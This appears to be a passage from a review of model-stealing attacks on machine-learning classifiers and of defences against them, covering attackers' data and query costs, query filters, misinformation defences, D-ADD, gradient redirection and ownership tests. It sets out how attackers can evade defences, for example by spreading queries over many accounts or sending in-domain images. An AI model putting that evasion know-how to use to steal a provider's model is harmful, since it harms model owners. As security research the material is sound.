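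That experiment gives the attacker original data, since both sets come from the same collection. A real attacker's data would differ more from the victim's. According to *SOREL-20M* (2020), companies train commercial malware detectors on tens to hundreds of millions of programs. EMBER also contains only measurements of each program, not the program itself, so an attacker couldn't use it to query a service that scans files.

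Fraud data is harder to get because payment records are private and each bank stores them in its own format. The attacker in *FRAUDability* (2023) can break into customers' accounts and watch their payments. Nearly all those payments would be legitimate, so the attacker would see few examples of fraud.

*Dagger* (2026), a study of stealing graph models, provides the closest evidence on what a copy learns from such lopsided data. When most answers belong to one class, the substitute becomes biased towards that class and its fidelity suffers. Like Copycat, the attack repeats examples of the rare classes, and it also adjusts the training loss to account for the repetition. Neither step can supply examples of kinds of fraud that the attacker has never seen.

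Ordinary fidelity scores can hide this failure. Suppose a share $h$ of all inputs is hostile, the copy agrees with the victim on every harmless input, and it misses a share $m$ of the hostile inputs that the victim catches. If the victim catches them all, the copy's fidelity is

$$1 - hm.$$

If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a copy that approves everything still has 99.9% fidelity. An attacker would have to measure fidelity separately on fraudulent payments, and a sample of 10,000 payments would contain only about ten.

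A copy trained mostly on harmless inputs could still learn something useful. If the victim model returns soft labels, its scores for unusual but honest payments show which features raise its fraud score. The copy would probably reproduce the victim's false alarms better than its ability to distinguish types of fraud.

### The price of a query and the price of a label

Even if suitable data exists, stealing may not be worth the trouble. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran and colleagues argue that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat because the attacker's costs are comparable to the owner's. They compare what each side pays for data and labels. The attack saves money only if

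$$n_A\,(p_A + c_A) < n\,(p + c).$$

On the right, the owner has $n$ examples and pays $c$ to collect each one and $p$ to label it. On the left, the attacker sends $n_A$ queries and pays $c_A$ to collect or make each input and $p_A$ for each answer.

Labelling CIFAR-10's 60,000 images would cost $2,400 at Amazon's 2024 price of four cents each. (Shafran and colleagues attribute this figure to Google, but by their own numbers Google would have charged $2,000.) They treat collecting the images as free because anyone can find such pictures online. An attacker would therefore break even at $0.00012 per query with the data-free attack, which uses 20 million queries, and at $0.80 per query when sending only 3,000 original images.

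The objection clearly holds for attacks that need millions of queries, unless queries are almost free. But at Microsoft's old price of $1 per thousand, 3,000 queries would cost only $3.

But the $0.80 figure overstates the attack's savings, because it compares the cost of labelling all 60,000 images with the cost of making a copy from only 3,000. Such a copy would be much worse than the victim. Even with a tenth of the training images, the copy was only 79.2% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the victim. The attacker could instead pay people to label the same 3,000 images for $120, so stealing saves money only if each query costs less than four cents, the price of one human label.

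The same reasoning applies to attackers without original data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it took five or six in-domain queries, or about twenty off-domain ones, to match one original query. The table shows the cost of replacing one original image that people have labelled for four cents.

| Attacker's data | Queries needed | Cost at $0.001 per query | Cost at $0.01 per query |
|---|---|---|---|
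| Original | 1 | 0.1 cents | 1 cent |
| In-domain | 5 to 6 | 0.5 to 0.6 cents | 5 to 6 cents |
| Off-domain | about 20 | about 2 cents | about 20 cents |

All three attackers save money at the lower price, but only the attacker with the original data does at the higher price. These estimates are rough because the off-domain rate comes from comparing different experiments and the prices are several years old. They also assume that, with enough queries, other data can match the results from the original data, which isn't always true. Still, they suggest that stealing an image classifier can be cheap and that a provider's prices affect which attacks make financial sense.

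Shafran and colleagues also conclude that an attacker can't save on both data and queries. This follows if the victim's answers to unrelated inputs reveal little about its task, as with the hybrid victims they built, but ordinary image classifiers reveal more. The attacks that copied CIFAR-10 models with 30,000 unrelated photographs, fewer than the 50,000 in the training set, saved on both, although the copies were about ten points less accurate than the victims.

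For everyday subjects, the objection may be even stronger than the calculation implies. Most results of a web search for pictures of frogs will show frogs, so each picture comes with a rough label. A thief who wants a model that recognises frogs and trucks may therefore not need to buy answers from anyone.

However, the formula leaves out the cost of training the model, which matters little for CIFAR-10 but a good deal for larger models. GraphCLIP took 56 hours to train on graphics processors, while Xu and colleagues trained their largest substitute in five minutes on a single graphics processor. GraphCLIP's owner had also paired graphs with written summaries, which the attacker didn't need. The owner's labelling bill can therefore greatly understate what an attacker saves.

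### The victim as a labelling service

Shafran and colleagues also tested what an attacker gains from the victim's answers. They trained substitutes on between 1% and 100% of the victim's training data, using three kinds of label: the victim's soft labels, its hard labels, and the true labels. At each size, the three substitutes were almost equally accurate, both on CIFAR-10 and on a language task. Soft labels did not speed up training either. They conclude that the victim is merely a "labeling oracle", a source of labels that the attacker could have bought elsewhere.

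This result was partly expected because the attackers' images came from the victim's own training set. A model usually labels almost all of its training examples correctly, so the victim's hard labels would have nearly matched the true ones. On new images, the CIFAR-10 victim would be wrong about 4.5% of the time and a weaker victim more often, so paying people to label the images could produce a better model than stealing.

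The tests also covered tasks with only three or ten classes. Soft labels (the victim's probabilities) did help when the attacker had little original data and filled the budget with very different images. The argument that attackers don't need them therefore applies only to attackers who already have matching data.

For attackers with matching data, the argument seems right about accuracy, but labels are often the expensive part. Truong and colleagues note that an attacker's data is easier to get because it needs no labels. A clinic may have 10,000 unlabelled scans. If a specialist charged $5 to grade each one, the labels would cost $50,000, while 10,000 queries at a tenth of a cent each would cost $10. Shafran and colleagues accept this exception and give medical data as their example.

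However, about three in ten of the answers the clinic gets on new scans would be wrong, because the retina victim model in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* was right only 71.1% of the time. Whether the saving is worthwhile therefore depends on the victim's accuracy as well as on what experts charge. The clinic also needs to have the scans already, because an outsider who has to buy them faces much of the owner's original cost.

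An attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's behaviour for reconnaissance can't use human labels instead of the victim's outputs, because people won't make the victim's mistakes. Shafran and colleagues restricted their study to attacks that aim for accuracy, so their argument doesn't apply to this attacker.

Matching the victim's behaviour is also harder than matching its accuracy. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* compared many substitutes that agreed with the same victim about equally often, using tables, medical images and text. The substitutes still differed considerably in other respects, including how fairly they treated different groups of people. Many different copies can fit the answers to a limited set of queries about equally well. An attacker who steals a credit model to learn how it treats one group of applicants would therefore need records from that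 group, even if a general sample of customers already produced a high-fidelity copy.

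## Can a provider detect or spoil queries from outside the task?

Off-domain photographs are the easiest queries for an attacker to collect and for a provider to recognise, because few honest customers would send a traffic-sign classifier thousands of pictures of kitchens and dogs. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, divides defences into detecting attacks and preventing them. A provider who can recognise off-domain queries can do both, by refusing to answer them or answering them wrongly.

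### A filter in front of the model

Atli and colleagues built such a filter in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. They took ResNet-101, a public network pre-trained on ImageNet, kept its features fixed, and trained a new last layer to tell the victim's training images from 90,000 random ImageNet photographs. This training takes minutes on an ordinary processor. The filter checks each query before it reaches the victim model.

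To test the filter, they used 10,000 other ImageNet photographs as attack queries and the victim's test images as honest ones.

| Victim's task | Attack queries caught | Honest queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% |
| Birds | 93% | 7% |
| Caltech objects | 63% | 44% |

The filter did almost as well against 20,000 photographs from OpenImages, a collection it had not trained on, so it seems to have learned what the victim's images look like and not just the features specific to ImageNet.

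Atli and colleagues conclude that the filter suits models with a specific task better than general-purpose ones. When the task is narrow, fewer ordinary photographs could be mistaken for a customer's queries. The Caltech model's task is broad enough that many ImageNet pictures are reasonable queries for it.

CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this rule well, because its ten everyday classes are common in ImageNet too. The explanation is probably image size. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged, so the filter may have learned to detect blur. If so, it might reject a customer's sharp photograph of a truck.

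### The cost of false alarms

If a service receives a million honest queries a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% leaves 10,000 of them unanswered, and a rate of 7% leaves 70,000. The Caltech rate of 44% would leave 440,000 unanswered and make the service useless.

Most alarms would also be false. If $n_A$ queries a day come from attackers and $n_H$ from customers, and the filter flags a share $t$ of the first and $f$ of the second, the share of alarms that are real is

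$$\frac{n_A t}{n_A t + n_H f}.$$

An attacker who sends the bird classifier 1,000 off-domain photographs a day sets off 930 alarms, while honest customers set off 70,000, so only 1.3% of the alarms come from the attacker. For the retina model, the share is 9%.

The provider can do better by counting alarms per account. An average customer who sends 1,000 bird photographs would trigger about 70 alarms, and the attacker about 930. But a customer with a bad camera may trigger far more than 70. Counting also fails if the attacker's queries come from many accounts. A filter that judges every query separately avoids that weakness, but the provider must then accept all the false alarms.

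### Wrong answers for unfamiliar inputs

Instead of refusing a suspicious query, the provider can return a believable wrong answer, which ends up in the attacker's training data. Kariyappa and Qureshi worked this out in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*:

1. The provider trains the victim on its own task and also on unrelated images, for which the victim should give every class the same probability. This makes it less confident about inputs from outside the task.
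2. The provider trains a second model, $M$, to give the correct class a low probability.
3. For each query, the system takes the victim's highest class probability, $p_{\max}$, and mixes the two models' answers:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,F_V(x) + \alpha\,M(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{1000\,(p_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

The factor of 1,000 makes the mixture almost a switch. With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.60, the victim supplies 99.995% of the answer to a query with $p_{\max}=0.61$, and $M$ supplies 99.995% of the answer to one with $p_{\max}=0.59$. The hybrid victims in Shafran and colleagues' experiment worked much the same way.

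In one test, the victim model recognised 17 kinds of flower, and the attacker sent it 50,000 ImageNet photographs. With the defence in place, the copy was only 14.3% accurate, compared with about 6% for guessing. An older defence that distorts the answers to all queries left the copy 63.6% accurate while degrading customers' answers by the same amount.

The defence lowered the victim's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%, so customers got wrong answers roughly five times as often. Kariyappa and Qureshi also report that the defence can lower a copy's accuracy by up to 40% while lowering the victim's by less than 0.5%, so a provider can choose a milder setting.

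These averages come from ordinary test images, so customers with unusual inputs are likely to fare worse. A victim model is less confident about a rare flower in bad light, so the system may deliberately give the wrong name, and the customer can't tell. Refusing to answer would be better for that customer. Atli and colleagues raise a similar objection to a scheme that marks stolen models with false answers. They say such answers may be unacceptable in applications like malware detection.

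Confidence can also be an unreliable way to detect queries from outside the task. When Atli and colleagues set a simple confidence detector to flag 5% of honest queries, it caught 39% of the attack queries on the bird model and 5% of those on the retina model. Extra training on unrelated images should improve detection, but these victim models had none.

### Judging an account by its recent queries

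Sixteen odd photographs in a row are much better evidence about a customer than a single one. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore judges each query together with the last few from the same account, usually 16 or 32 in total.

For every class $c$, the provider stores the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the victim's features on its training images. The covariance records how the features vary together. The detector groups the account's recent queries by the class that the victim gave them, computes the same statistics, $m_c$ and $S_c$, and measures the distance

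$$d_c = \lVert \mu_c - m_c \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_c + S_c - 2(\Sigma_c S_c)^{1/2}\right].$$

The first term is large if the pictures that the victim labelled "wren" differ on average from real wrens, and the second is large if they vary in a different way. The account's score is the average distance across classes, weighted by the number of queries in each. Because the comparison is made class by class, a customer who photographs only gulls does not get a high score for that reason alone. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system returns a random answer.

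Mei and colleagues tested the defence against Knockoff Nets with off-domain images and soft labels, and against DFMS, a data-free attack, with hard labels. The table gives the copies' accuracy.

| Victim's task | Guessing | Off-domain, no defence | Off-domain, adaptive misinformation | Off-domain, D-ADD | Data-free, no defence | Data-free, D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 97.2% | 83.5% | 10.2% | 98.0% | 12.7% |
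| Clothing | 10% | 48.7% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 73.8% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 87.1% | 77.2% | 12.4% | 89.0% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 3.2% | 68.7% | 2.9% |
| Flowers | 6% | 82.4% | 27.2% | 6.9% | 67.1% | 5.6% |

D-ADD reduced every copy to roughly the level of guessing. The victims' own accuracy fell by 0.28 points for digits and 0.37 for CIFAR-100, and not at all for the other three. (The paper's text puts the worst loss below 0.1%, which its own table contradicts.)

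These accuracy figures again assume that customers' images come from the victim's own collection. In a separate test of the detector, the honest customers of the CIFAR-10 model sent pictures from STL-10, which has nearly the same classes but a different source. With the threshold set to accept 95% of honest queries, the detector let through 5.7% of the attack queries, compared with 0.03% when customers sent CIFAR-10 test images. Judging each query by the victim's confidence instead let through 57.8%. Even with the detector, a service that receives a million honest queries a day would give random answers to 50,000 of them at this threshold.

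The method also requires the provider to know which queries come from the same customer. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread queries over many accounts, but estimate that this would take thousands. A large company might manage that, since Anthropic's allegations of February 2026 involved 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Small changes to every answer

In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth present a defence called gradient redirection. It alters the soft labels in every answer so that a model trained on them learns badly, and it doesn't try to identify attackers.

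When a substitute with weights $\theta$ trains on an answer $y$, its weights move in the direction $G^{\mathsf T}y$, where row $k$ of $G$ is the gradient of $\log F_A(x)_k$ with respect to $\theta$. The provider picks a harmful direction $z$ and looks for the altered answer $\tilde y$ that pushes the weights furthest that way:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \langle G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y,\, z\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \tilde y_k = 1,\quad \tilde y_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \lvert \tilde y_k - y_k\rvert \le \epsilon.$$

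Each class has a matching entry in $Gz$. In the best solution, the provider moves up to $\epsilon/2$ of probability from the classes with the lowest entries to the class with the highest. Suppose the bird classifier answers 60% sparrow, 30% wren and 10% gull, and that sparrow has the lowest entry and gull the highest. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the customer receives 50% sparrow, 30% wren and 20% gull, so the top answer is still "sparrow".

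The provider can't see the attacker's network, so the calculation uses a stand-in network. Mazeika and colleagues trained their stand-in on the attacker's own queries and assumed for simplicity that these all arrived in one batch. A real provider wouldn't know which queries to use, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

They tested attackers with related images, chosen from ImageNet classes that match the victim's, and attackers with images from another dataset. The table shows the copies' accuracy when each defence lowers the victim's accuracy by one point.

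| Victim's task | Attacker's images | No defence | Adaptive misinformation | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Related | 91.0% | 89.6% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated | 89.8% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Related | 64.5% | 61.8% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unrelated | 55.5% | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| Birds | Related | 59.7% | 46.2% | 45.9% |
| Birds | Unrelated | 58.7% | 35.3% | 42.1% |

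Gradient redirection lowered the copy's accuracy by similar amounts whether the attacker used related or unrelated images. Adaptive misinformation depends on queries being unfamiliar, and on the bird task it lowered accuracy by 23 points for the copy made with unrelated images but only 13.5 points for the copy made with related ones.

Neither defence came close to stopping the theft of the CIFAR-10 model, and a copy with 83.6% accuracy may be good enough for many purposes. The one-point drop in the service's accuracy also reflects only changes in the top class. When Mazeika and colleagues limited the average total change in the probabilities to 0.1, the CIFAR-10 copy made from related images lost only half a point. Most of the protection therefore comes from larger distortions, which hurt customers who rely on the probabilities. The approach is much less useful to a service that returns only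 hard labels, which has no probabilities to adjust.

### Attackers who send what customers send

An attacker who queries the bird classifier with photographs of birds looks like a customer. If the two draw their photographs from the same distribution, any filter must flag the same share of both, so blocking half of the attack means turning away half of the customers. More generally, for an attacker's distribution $P_A$ and the customers' distribution $P_C$,

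$$\Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{attacker}] - \Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{customer}] \le \mathrm{TV}(P_A, P_C),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. If the distance is 0.2 and the provider tolerates 1% false alarms, no filter for single queries can catch more than 21% of the attack.

Atli and colleagues think this limit is inherent in every defence that looks for unfamiliar inputs. They also think it is unrealistic to assume that attackers lack matching data, because they can get it from public datasets, search engines and companies that sell data.

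Examining all of an account's queries together gives the provider more evidence, since small differences add up. But this helps only if attackers differ from customers more than customers differ from one another. Mei and colleagues say that their method, D-ADD, assumes customers' queries resemble the training data more than attackers' queries do. D-ADD could not distinguish an attacker with STL-10 pictures from the honest customers in their test.

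Altered answers don't face this limit, at least in theory. *Model Privacy* (2025) finds that a provider can protect a model while keeping the service good, even when the attacker and the customers send exactly the same kind of queries. The errors in the answers can depend on one another, so they need not average out as the attacker collects more answers. The results cover simple learning methods, such as nearest neighbours and polynomial regression, when the provider knows which one the attacker uses. Gradient redirection is the nearest practical equivalent, and its effect on CIFAR-10 was modest.

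Filters change which data is useful to an attacker. In one test of D-ADD, the attacker had 5,000 original CIFAR-10 images and 50,000 from CIFAR-100. Without a defence, adding the CIFAR-100 images raised the copy's accuracy from 70.5% to 89.4%. With D-ADD, the copy made from the mixture reached only 27.5%, so adding the unrelated images made the copy worse.

How much the filter protects a model depends on how scarce the model's type of data is. It gives a bird classifier little protection, because pictures of birds are easy to find. The attacker has to find out what the model does and collect suitable photographs, but then needs fewer queries than before. The filter could be a serious obstacle to stealing a model that works on retina scans or bank records, because that data is hard to get. Classifying retina scans was also one of the tasks on which the filter made the fewest mistakes.

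### Prices, query limits and proof of ownership

A provider can still make queries slower or more expensive for an attacker with matching data. Atli and colleagues consider charging customers in advance for more than 100,000 queries, which would make it costly to open many accounts. They object that this would shut out customers who can't afford it, and that such measures, like query limits, only delay the theft.

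Daily query limits also cause the least delay for the attackers filters miss, who send in-domain images. At 1,000 queries a day, sending 100,000 unrelated photographs takes more than three months, while sending 5,000 in-domain ones takes five days.

The provider can also try to prove afterwards that a rival's model is a copy. One way is to give a few deliberately false answers, which a copy will learn and later repeat. Atli and colleagues note that the provider can check for these answers only if the thief lets the public query the copy.

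*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for copied models. The provider adds random noise to the victim's features, then measures how much the suspect model's features reveal about the victim's on a set of test images. If this measure exceeds a threshold, the suspect counts as a copy. Shen and colleagues prove limits on the chances of accusing an innocent developer and of missing a thief, and both limits shrink exponentially as the number of test images grows. On CIFAR-10, the test separated copies from independent models perfectly for all four network designs tried, and the noise lowered the victims' accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points.

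The owner needs the suspect model's internal features for this test. A thief who sells only predictions won't reveal them, so the owner would probably need a court order. Shen and colleagues define an independent model as one trained from scratch on unrelated data. An honest competitor may well have started from the same public pre-trained model as the victim, or used similar photographs, so its model could look more like a stolen one than the independent models in their experiments did.
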